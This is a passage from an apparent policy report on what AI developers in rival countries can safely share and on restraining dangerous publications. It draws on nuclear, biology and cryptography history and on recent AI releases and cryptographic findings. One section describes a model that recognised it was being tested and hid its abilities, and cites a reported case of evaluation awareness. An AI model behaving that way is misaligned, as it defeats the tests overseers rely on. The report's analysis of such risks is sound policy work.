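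The contributors use the term "areas of mutual interest" for research and information that developers can work on together with little risk to themselves. One of the clearest examples is a filter that removes instructions for making biological weapons from the text used to train models. Such filters are easy to pass on, and no developer gains from having that text in its data. The contributors also include some less obvious candidates:

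- thresholds for deciding when a risk has become unacceptable;
- ways to manage open-weight models, which spread across borders and which no single developer can control;
- devices built into chips that could prove a company is keeping a commitment without revealing its secrets;
- shared systems for reporting incidents;
- common standards for identifying AI agents, meaning systems that act on their own, and for letting them communicate.

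They compare this with aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but work together on safety information and standards. The comparison suits incident reports quite well, because a crash frightens passengers away from both companies' aircraft, and a serious AI accident could have the same effect on AI products. It suits attacks on models less well. A report of a cracked wing doesn't help anyone bring down an aeroplane, but a report of a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards shows readers how to defeat them. Boeing and Airbus also don't have to worry that the other will use better safety methods in a war.

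The contributors make an exception for areas of "sensitive intellectual property", and it could be a large one. Many of the most useful safety methods are part of how a company trains its models, so the company could call almost any of them sensitive.

The Consensus is good evidence that engineers and scientists on both sides can agree on a list, but weaker evidence that the list is right, because it cites Bucknall and colleagues for the idea of mutual interest and several people, including Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann, worked on both documents. The Consensus also counts some risk evaluations among the promising areas, although Bucknall and colleagues rated evaluations as harder to share than verification or protocols. The two positions are compatible only if "some" means the less sensitive evaluations. The research agenda does not bind the governments or companies whose staff signed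 up to it.

### Locks for an enemy's weapons

States have faced this choice before. In the early 1960s, at one of the most dangerous times in the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain why this was possible, drawing on *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's study of this and other cases of American nuclear help. Both governments saw the benefit of preventing an accident that could start a war. The early locks were also simple enough that Americans could explain how they worked without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons, and Soviet engineers could then build their own.

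But when China sought help with such locks in the 1990s, the United States refused. By then American engineers were building the locks deep inside their warheads, so explaining a modern lock would have revealed part of the warhead's design. In the same decade American laboratories worked with Russian ones to secure nuclear material, which also took detailed technical cooperation, but relations with Russia were unusually warm.

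The complexity of a safety technology and the trust between countries together explain why the United States helped a bitter enemy in the 1960s but refused a less hostile country thirty years later. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises Jeffrey Ding's argument that a simple safety technology can be shared through a description alone, while a complex one requires engineers from both sides to work closely together. Because each side then risks exposing secrets, it will agree only if it trusts the other a good deal.

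Trust can also disappear after the work has begun. China and the United States opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing about ten years ago. Official cooperation has since broken down, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, although experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. A body that coordinates AI research should therefore prefer projects that leave something useful if one side withdraws, such as a finished standard or a tool that each side can run on its own.

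Sharing is harder in AI than it was in the nuclear cases, for two reasons. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that when nuclear cooperation with China began, after the political opening of the 1970s, the United States led in every part of the field and China was a latecomer eager to learn. The two countries are much closer in AI, so an American laboratory has more reason to fear losing its lead by helping. A method that makes a chatbot more reliable may also win customers, whereas a lock on a warhead has no commercial value.

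Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, lists further objections to the comparison: AI is a general-purpose technology, private companies do much of the research, and digital systems are hard to detect. She argues that the comparison can still be useful, because we learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. In this case, the lesson is that rivals can share the simplest ideas most easily. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and that agreement needs no engineering. A lock for AI models, built into chips or into the model itself, would probably be so complex that sharing it would require the kind of trust that China and the United States lacked in the 1990s.

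### Four findings and who should get them

Suppose an American laboratory makes four discoveries in the same month and wants to know what it can tell China's researchers and officials. The answers below apply the four tests and Jeffrey Ding's point about complexity. They cover only sharing with a rival, since publishing worldwide raises further questions.

**A test for biological-weapons knowledge.** The laboratory has written 300 questions that show whether a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The questions reveal which steps are difficult, and someone building a harmful model could use the score to track progress, although the test itself does not make any model more capable. The questions and answers should go only to the laboratory's own government and a few vetted biologists. A Chinese AI safety institute could receive a description of the subjects covered, the scoring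 method and the score at which the laboratory adds safeguards. Early trials suggest that the two sides could later test a Chinese model in a secure computing environment that keeps the questions hidden.

**A method for reading a model's internal states** examines the numbers inside a model as it works and detects when the model gives an answer that it represents internally as false. The laboratory can demonstrate the method on an open-weight model without revealing the design of its own. A rival might use the method to find and fix errors and so build a better product, and someone might use it to locate and remove a model's safeguards. Unless trials show that either effect is large, the laboratory should send the method and the code to Chinese safety researchers. It should share what it learned about its own unreleased model only with its auditors and its own government.

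**A more efficient training method** cuts the computing power needed to train a model by 30%. It fails both capability tests and makes no model safer, so the rival should not get it, except perhaps as part of a bargain for restraint like the one that Stafford and Trager modelled. The size of the saving may still need to be shared, because 70 chips can now do the work of 100, and any agreed limit on chips would allow more training than the negotiators intended. An inspection body that both sides trust should learn that figure, but not how the method works.

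**A report of a model deceiving its testers.** The model recognised that it was being tested and hid what it could do. Of the four findings, this is the most important to share widely and quickly, because other developers may be relying on tests that no longer work. The case is realistic. In 2026 the testing group Apollo Research found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 remarked so often on being tested that the results were not reliable evidence of its real behaviour, and Anthropic reported this publicly. The laboratory should tell developers and safety institutes in both countries what the model did, what kind of test it recognised and how the staff noticed. It should leave out the model's size, scores and training details, which would show how far ahead the laboratory is. It should give the full record to its own government's institute.

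In three of the four cases, the answer is to share part of the finding and withhold the rest. Separating the two parts takes skill and an understanding of both the research and what a rival could do with it.

### Safety methods that also make models more useful

Critics of this sorting doubt that anyone can separate safety research from capability research. If they are right, a programme of shared safety research would transfer capabilities to rivals under the label of safety.

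An obvious example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings and moved from safety research into commercial chatbots. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for the same problem in the tests researchers use to measure safety. They combined 26 chat models' scores on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score per model, using the weighting that best captured how the models differed. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking on ability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and zero would mean they were unrelated.

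Two tests of "alignment", which measured how much people or an AI judge liked a model's answers, had correlations of 79% and 62% with ability. The average correlation between tests of ordinary ability was about 68%. By this measure, the alignment tests were hardly different from ability tests, and a company could raise its scores on them simply by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when a company presents such gains as safety progress. They also found it hard to predict which safety tests would be closely tied to ability, so a committee would struggle to sort research by title alone.

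But these correlations compare models with one another and do not show what a particular safety method does. Older children read better and cross roads more safely than younger ones, but road-safety lessons do not teach reading. In addition, the two tests measured whether people liked an answer, which has little to do with whether a model hides its abilities or would help make a weapon. Ren and colleagues themselves point to methods that made models much more resistant to attack without making them generally more capable.

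Some safety methods remove abilities from a model. In one experiment that the Singapore contributors cite, researchers filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's training data. The model was more than ten times as resistant to later attempts to teach it that material as models given other safeguards after training. A rival that copied this method would have a model that knew less about biological weapons.

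The overlap is therefore large for methods that make a model follow instructions or please its users, and small for many methods that check, restrict or filter it. Researchers can look for overlap before they share anything by using the checklist in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They must describe a way their work could speed up general capabilities and state whether it helps with goals such as reasoning, planning or efficiency. A more reliable check would be to apply the method to an open-weight model and measure the model's general abilities before and after. If its scores on ordinary tasks rose noticeably, the method would belong with capability research, regardless of how its inventors labelled it.

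Even a method that improves the product may be worth sharing if the rival already has something as good. Teaching a Chinese company today how to train a chatbot on people's ratings would change nothing, because Chinese companies already do it. Whether to share a new method depends on what the sender fears most. A method that makes a model more obedient to its operators protects everyone if the main danger is that a rival will lose control of its model, but it makes the threat worse if the main danger is what those operators will order the model to do.

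## What earlier attempts to restrain publication achieved

A laboratory gains little by withholding a finding if another laboratory publishes it a month later. Scientists in other fields have therefore tried to coordinate their restraint. The debates over nuclear fission, cryptography and influenza were mainly about what to publish, while those over gene splicing and mirror life were about whether to do the experiments at all.

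### Szilard's appeal, 1939

In 1935 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard proposed that physicists share dangerous nuclear results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He was thinking of a chain reaction, in which each atom that breaks up sets off others. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, British physicists responded coolly. They found secrecy alien to science and thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was reasonable, since nobody knew of a nuclear process that could sustain one.

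In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany found that neutrons can split uranium. If each split released enough new neutrons, a reactor, and perhaps a bomb, would be possible. Szilard, by now in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris in February 1939 to say that he might soon cable to ask for secrecy. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Paris that he was working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the Paris group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing and, after a long argument, had just asked *Physical Review* to delay their papers.

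A chain reaction depended on the number of neutrons released per fission, which was still unpublished. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed scheme to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals to prove who was first, but editors would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined in.

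Joliot-Curie refused, cabling that the proposal was reasonable but too late because an American press release had already reported neutrons from uranium. Those neutrons were a harmless by-product, too few to sustain a chain reaction. Weart found other reasons for the refusal. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, needed to publish first to win money for nuclear power, and expected copies to reach Germany anyway. He also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as he knew, by two refugees. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive.

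On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The article convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. One of them warned the British government, and three wrote to ministries in Berlin. Szilard's plan failed even though only two groups, in Paris and at Columbia, were doing this kind of experiment at the time.

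### The American review committee, 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard asked the US government's uranium committee to act, and an admiral who was present suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard held back his own paper on reactors. He also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a prediction that reactors could produce a new element, later named plutonium, that would itself undergo fission. But in June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a paper by Berkeley scientists who had described the first step towards that element without noticing the connection with fission.

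Physicists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin win support for a review committee under the National Research Council. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of 1945, journal editors sent papers they were unsure about publishing to Breit, who usually circulated them to the other five members of his panel on uranium and then told the editors whether to print. No law required anyone to take part. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Szilard had gone further and suggested extra pay for young physicists, who needed publications to establish their reputations.

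This time restraint held. In March 1946 the editor of the *Physical Review* sent 18 withheld letters and articles to be printed, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). Two of these papers reported the discovery of plutonium and had been withheld since early 1941. Their authors still received credit despite the delay, and two of the authors shared a Nobel Prize in 1951.

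The physicists had changed their minds because of the war. Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Breit's plan was also easier to run than Szilard's, since it needed only American editors, and most of the physicists soon moved into war work and had little to publish.

The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that voluntary restraint grew by stages into civilian government secrecy and then military secrecy. The people who set it up expected it to be temporary, and even military planners expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war.

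### What Germany and the Soviet Union missed

The most famous withheld result concerned graphite. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few. Fermi wanted to publish and lost his temper when Szilard objected, but a senior colleague at Columbia asked him to keep the figure secret. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, and the German programme came to rely on heavy water, which was scarce. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war. *Piles of piles* (2020) also attributes Germany's dependence on Norwegian heavy water to Bothe's error.

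Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reexamined the German reports and disagree with this account. A German calculation had found that carbon could work as a moderator only if its neutron absorption was no more than 7.8 millibarns. Bothe measured 9.2 for his graphite and, after subtracting absorption by the impurities he could detect, 7.5 for carbon itself. The modern figure for pure carbon is about 3.2. But even with the measurement corrected, his graphite's absorption was 7.7, mostly because it contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. A colleague found the boron a few months later, and the German army's reviewers knew about it in 1942. They gave up on graphite because they thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make.

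The Americans had the same trouble with boron. They overcame it by using an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania and securing the highest wartime priority for about 250 tons of graphite. Germany was short of all kinds of coke, and its imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940.

Keeping Fermi's carbon measurement secret probably mattered less than Weart believed. Fermi's first figure for carbon's neutron absorption was 3.0 millibarns, which Park and colleagues think he reached by luck. Werner Heisenberg had predicted the same value in 1939, so the Germans would have learned from publication that he was right and that their sample was impure. They might then have looked harder for pure carbon, but they would still have lacked the coke needed to make it.

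The lack of published papers on fission alerted a Soviet physicist to secret work on a bomb, but there is little evidence that his inference started the Soviet programme. In 1942 Georgy Flerov looked through foreign journals for work on fission and found that British, American and German authors had published nothing for two years. He correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb in secret and wrote to Stalin to say so. Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) says that Stalin promptly set up a programme, but according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. In the museum's *David Holloway’s Interview*, the historian explains that spies had sent Moscow a British report on the feasibility of a bomb in October 1941 and that nobody acted on it. He traces Stalin's order of September 1942 to intelligence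 about German work.

Soviet physicists had also learned a good deal before the journals stopped publishing nuclear research. Maslov proposed military work on atomic energy in his February 1941 *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, and noted that most of the recent research he relied on had appeared abroad. Two other Soviet physicists calculated that a bomb might need only ten kilograms of uranium, using a method that Rudolf Peierls had published in Britain after wondering whether he should.

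### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Some of them worried that a harmless gut bacterium might acquire genes from a tumour virus and escape. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues, writing for a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied with the request.

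The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, some from the Soviet Union, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace it with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and researchers would not do the most dangerous experiments. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now argued against restrictions. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines along these lines, and scientists who broke them could lose their grants. The agency began relaxing the rules within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

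Asilomar restrained experiments but left publication free, though it is often held up as the model of scientific restraint. It dealt with accidents, and the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda while the Soviet Union was secretly starting to apply the new genetics to them. It also came just before commercial money entered the field. Stanford applied for a patent on gene splicing in November 1974, and Genentech opened in 1976. The guidelines did not bind private companies. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists in public institutions have to act early, because it is too late once corporate scientists dominate a field.

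### Cryptography, 1977 to 1981

The National Security Agency (NSA) makes codes for the US government and breaks those of others. Until the 1970s it had little competition from American universities. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford described public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. In 1977, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) introduced RSA, a practical way to do this.

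In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) that presenting cryptography research at international meetings might violate arms export law. MIT stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper while its lawyers reviewed the matter, then resumed. Martin Hellman presented his group's results on schedule. In 1978 the US government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices and withdrew both after protests.

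The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. In February 1981, a study group of academics, lawyers and an NSA representative recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send the agency their manuscripts before publication, and the agency could ask for changes. A small committee would advise on disputes, but authors could still refuse. George Davida, a computer scientist who had received one of the secrecy orders, was the only dissenter. He thought that even voluntary restraints would damage research and that the agency had not shown they were needed.

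Some researchers submitted papers, but the scheme never held back the field. The most important ideas were already in print, and the reviewer had an interest in keeping encryption weak. Secrecy had not prevented rediscovery either. In 1997 the British government revealed that its cryptographers had worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography by the mid-1970s and kept them secret. American researchers found the same ideas independently only a few years later, and their published versions went on to protect online shopping and banking.

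### H5N1 influenza, 2011 to 2012

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Two laboratories with American public funding, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. The laboratories submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

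In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The journals delayed the papers. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they later extended to a year.

The papers were never redacted. Health officials tracking the virus wanted to know which mutations to look for, and there was no working system for sending the full papers only to them. In February, experts convened by the World Health Organization favoured publishing in full. After reviewing revised manuscripts that explained the risks and benefits more clearly, the American board reversed its advice at the end of March, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both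 were published in full by the end of June.

The board had been asked for its view only after the experiments were finished and Fouchier had described his at a conference. The US government responded in March 2012 by adopting a policy of reviewing risky federally funded research both before it starts and while it is under way.

### Mirror life since 2024

Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and have few predators. They thought building one was at least a decade away. They asked researchers not to attempt it, and funders not to pay for it, unless new evidence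 showed that it would be safe.

They published their reasoning in a technical report of about 300 pages. This showed any ill-intentioned reader what to aim for, but they could hardly have persuaded a whole field to stop without explaining why. A conference in Paris followed in June 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. Scientists still disagree about which research to restrict, since mirror-image molecules could make long-lasting drugs and are not dangerous in themselves. Heeding the warning has required little sacrifice so far, because no laboratory was close to creating a mirror organism.

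### Which conditions AI shares

The table compares the cases on the conditions that seem to have mattered most.

| Case | Laboratories involved | Commercial stakes | Rediscovery | Role of the state | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Two on the key measurement | Hopes of nuclear power | Within weeks | Almost none | Failed in about two months |
| Fission, from 1940 | A few in each country | Small in wartime | Several countries on similar paths | Growing, then total | Held until 1946 |
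| Recombinant DNA | Dozens | Just beginning | Easy for specialists | Main funder | Pause held, then guidelines |
| Cryptography | A few universities | Growing | Within a few years | Wanted secrecy for itself | Publication went on |
| H5N1 | Two, in a small field | Small | Feasible for specialists | Funder and adviser | Delay of some months |
| Mirror life | A few, on components | Mostly in drugs | Nothing yet to rediscover | Slight | No mirror organism so far |

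Szilard found it hard to restrain publication even though few laboratories were involved. Frontier AI also has few leading developers, but they have much more money at stake than Joliot-Curie had in research funds, and others can quickly rediscover unpublished methods, as DeepSeek showed with R1.

AI also lacks the gatekeepers that made restraint work elsewhere. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office, and most American gene-splicing researchers depended on one funder. AI researchers can post papers and code online themselves, and companies fund their own research. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) adds that because AI has progressed so fast, its researchers have had less time to develop publication norms than researchers in biosecurity or cybersecurity.

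AI also differs from the graphite case because an algorithmic insight partly makes up for a shortage of chips, while no published measurement could have given Germany clean coke. Withholding such an insight could therefore set a rival back more than Fermi's silence set Germany back, but only while it stayed secret, which might not be long. The British report on the bomb reached Moscow about three months after it was finished, and Toby Ord, one of the scholars whose work Hatz reviews, expects key AI ideas to leak even from a laboratory guarded like Los Alamos.

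Missing papers may reveal less in AI than they did in physics. Flerov could infer something from their absence because physicists had been publishing freely until then. AI companies already withhold their best methods for commercial reasons, so one more omission would not stand out. But a formal agreement not to publish on a particular subject would show outsiders which subject to investigate.

In these cases, hostile governments never agreed to hold back the same papers. Breit's committee kept secrets from an enemy. Americans and Soviets met at Asilomar to prevent accidents that neither side wanted, but both remained free to publish whatever they found.

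## Reviewing, delaying and staging publication

The American board that reviewed the H5N1 papers became involved late and had to improvise. If AI laboratories agreed on a procedure in advance, each would know what to do as soon as it suspected a result was dangerous. AI companies already take several of the necessary steps, but each takes them in its own way and makes most of the decisions itself.

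### Seven steps and who takes them

The table gives a full procedure in order.

| Step | Who usually decides now | What an international body could add |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for risk | The researchers and their employer | Common thresholds for sending a result to review |
| Outside review | The laboratory, which picks the reviewers | A shared pool of reviewers from several countries |
| Choosing how much to release | The laboratory | Standard levels of detail |
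| Setting the delay | The laboratory, sometimes with its government | A maximum length and a fixed end date |
| Telling those who can defend | The laboratory or its government | A list of whom to tell in each country |
| Publishing in full | The laboratory, with a journal or conference if it uses one | Simultaneous release and proof of who was first |
| Checking the decision later | Often nobody | A register of forecasts and outcomes |

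Researchers can screen a project before they start and again when the results come in, asking whether the work could help someone do serious harm, how many people could use it and whether anyone could stop them. Laboratories could agree on a common threshold for review, such as any method that removes the safeguards from several companies' models. Without a common threshold, the most cautious laboratory holds back its papers while its rivals publish, and it loses credit and perhaps customers.

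Outside reviewers need to understand the result and have nothing to gain from the decision on whether to publish it. Anthropic used such reviewers in 2026 for mathematical results on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. On 16 November it showed the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which advises on how to disclose weaknesses in encryption. The results and the group's assessment were published together two weeks later. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the new attack required far too much computation to threaten the current standards, and organisations should keep adopting them. The reviewers also urged AI laboratories to report which encryption systems they had failed to break and how hard they had tried, to help people choose which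 to rely on. None of CIRG's 21 members lists an affiliation with a Chinese institution. A group meant to reassure both the United States and China would need reviewers from both countries.

A laboratory can publish a finding at several levels of detail. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists basic results, detailed results, code, data, trained models and easy-to-use tools. A scientific insight mostly helps experts who could not quite have reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, and a trained model's weights help those who can't afford to train one. A company that publishes its paper but withholds the weights therefore hinders amateurs but hardly slows a rival state.

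The delay should last about as long as defenders need to protect themselves, and it needs an end date so that it does not become permanent by default. Who counts as a defender can be a political question. A company can fix a flaw in its own product, but if the flaw is in encryption that banks everywhere use, an international body would have to decide whether and how soon to warn a rival country's banks.

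Scientists who delay publication risk losing credit to someone who publishes first. To protect their claim, a body could let each laboratory deposit a digital fingerprint of its paper, a short code that can later prove the paper existed on that date without revealing its contents. If reviewers saw that two laboratories had the same result, they could arrange for both to publish on the same day. In 1940, Gregory Breit similarly protected physicists' credit by promising that delayed papers would carry their original dates when published.

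About a year after publication, someone should check whether anyone misused the result, when others found it independently, and what defenders did with the time the delay gave them. Nobody can observe the harm that a delay prevented, but a register of rediscovery dates would help with later decisions about delaying publication.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Shevlane and Dafoe propose making these decisions by asking whether publishing a finding would help people misuse it more than it would help people prevent misuse.

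How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply the finding but not to make the discovery themselves. A laboratory should consider all likely attackers, not only the most capable. A government that runs disinformation campaigns may have its own AI researchers, but many fraudsters do not.

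How much publication helps defenders also depends on how many more people would work on a solution, whether a good one is possible and how much it would cost to put in place everywhere. Publication may do little for large technology companies, because they employ many AI researchers and might well have found the insight themselves.

Disclosing software flaws usually does well on this test. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own. This is why software security usually relies on coordinated disclosure with a short delay.

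People in AI borrowed this habit and the arguments for it, but the same conditions may not hold. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a weakness in the master-key systems that hotels and offices use. Owners could fix it only by replacing every lock, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Much AI misuse is even harder to fix because it exploits the way people deal with each other. For example, criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. This works because people recognise each other by voice, which no software update can change.

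Automatic detection helps less than it might seem to. Grover is a model that writes fake news articles. When its developers first removed the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect. To use even a good detector of fake voices, a telephone company might have to monitor ordinary calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication harms security in a significant share of AI cases, and more often than in software. They leave out the other benefits of open research, such as economic growth and outside scrutiny of laboratories, so research may still be worth publishing even if it harms security.

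Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rejecting the common excuse that someone else will soon publish anyway. This advice makes more sense for a body that can get many laboratories to hold back together than for one laboratory acting alone.

The test's results also vary now that AI systems can find software flaws themselves. When a model finds a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker can still fix it within weeks. Shevlane and Dafoe's warning applies better to fake voices. Encryption falls in between because replacements exist but take years to install.

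### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. It worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, reviews and comments, so it withheld the larger versions and described this as an experiment in responsible disclosure. It released the model in four steps, starting with a version with 124 million weights in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between steps it watched for misuse, and it gave some outside researchers early access to study the risks.

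In August, before the last step, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version of the full-sized model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They wanted to show that withholding the weights was futile because a malicious group could easily do the same. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often wait only about a month, whereas OpenAI waited several.

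Other researchers also objected to the delay. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first argued that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a model in full, he argued instead that the dangers were a reason for openness, because defenders needed the tools. Grover's makers published their code at once, gave the weights of the larger models to researchers who asked by email, and released those weights to everyone several months later.

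When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. This may mean that the delay worked, or that the model was never dangerous enough to need one. The students released their model after about six months, with modest funds and no inside help, which shows how long such a delay can last once a company has described its method. OpenAI did not yet sell access to its models, so it gave up less revenue by waiting than a frontier company would today.

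### Checks on papers

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and universities, cited GPT-2 as a pilot when it published six recommendations in 2021:

- researchers should disclose more about their work in their papers;
- they should make it normal to discuss the possible consequences;
- research leaders should review consequences earlier in a project;
- they should commend staff who identify harmful ones;
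- conferences and journals should consider consequences in peer review;
- they should set up a separate review for risky papers.

The extra disclosures would cover a paper's contribution, the researchers' reasons for doing the work, its likely consequences, and how much computing power they used. The bigger the contribution, the more responsibility the researchers would have to think about its effects. These are sensible habits for most of the field, but rivals would also like to know how much computing power a frontier model used, so that figure might have to go only to reviewers.

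NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, ran the largest experiment with such rules. In 2020 it required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, and in 2021 it introduced a checklist that covered ethics, social effects and whether others could reproduce the results. Reviewers in 2020 could not reject a paper because of its impact statement alone. Authors write such a statement after they have finished the research and may have posted it online, so it can do little to stop a dangerous paper. Writing one can teach researchers to screen their next project, although some told the Partnership that they did not feel equipped to predict consequences.

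The Partnership acknowledged that review could create a false sense of security or make researchers resentful. It also listed some missing resources that an international body could supply: advisers who understand the risks, better access to qualified reviewers and a way to grade research by risk.

### Restricted releases in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on sale. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws before attackers had similar tools. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted the company's case that the software industry needed time to prepare.

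According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic withheld the model but published a 244-page report on its abilities, the first time it had done so for a model it was not selling. At the time, it announced no plan for a commercial release. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, it released two models of the same class. Claude Fable 5, for general use, passes high-risk requests to an older model, while Mythos 5 lifts some of these safeguards for trusted partners.

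Restricting a model is easier than restricting a paper, because the company can watch how customers use the model, add safeguards and cut off access. But Anthropic chose which defenders got access and when. The unofficial site mythos.one lists Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other American organisations as launch partners. It also lists more than 40 other organisations and $100 million in usage credits. People everywhere benefit when these partners repair their software, but a Chinese maker of operating systems would have needed its own invitation. An international body could instead choose participants by the software they maintain.

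In a case from July, Mythos Preview, working largely on its own for about 60 hours, found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents that experts had studied for two years. HAWK's designers confirmed the problem and withdrew the method from an American standards competition (Birch, 2026, *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*). Disclosure was especially useful here because HAWK was still under evaluation. Attackers had little to exploit, and publishing the weakness kept HAWK out of a future standard.

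In November Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found two ways to attack 1024-bit RSA with fewer resources. Security agencies had told people years earlier to stop using keys of that size. Keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). Defenders could already protect themselves by switching to longer keys, and the announcement gave them another reason to hurry. Owners of old equipment that was hard to upgrade bore most of the risk.

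The companies handled a more serious finding differently. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. The remedy is to move to newer encryption standards, which the companies expect to do by the middle of 2027. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) gives the start of 2031 as the American and British target for the change. Withholding the methods is easier to justify here than it would have been for HAWK or for old RSA keys, because defenders need much more time.

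### What a delay is worth

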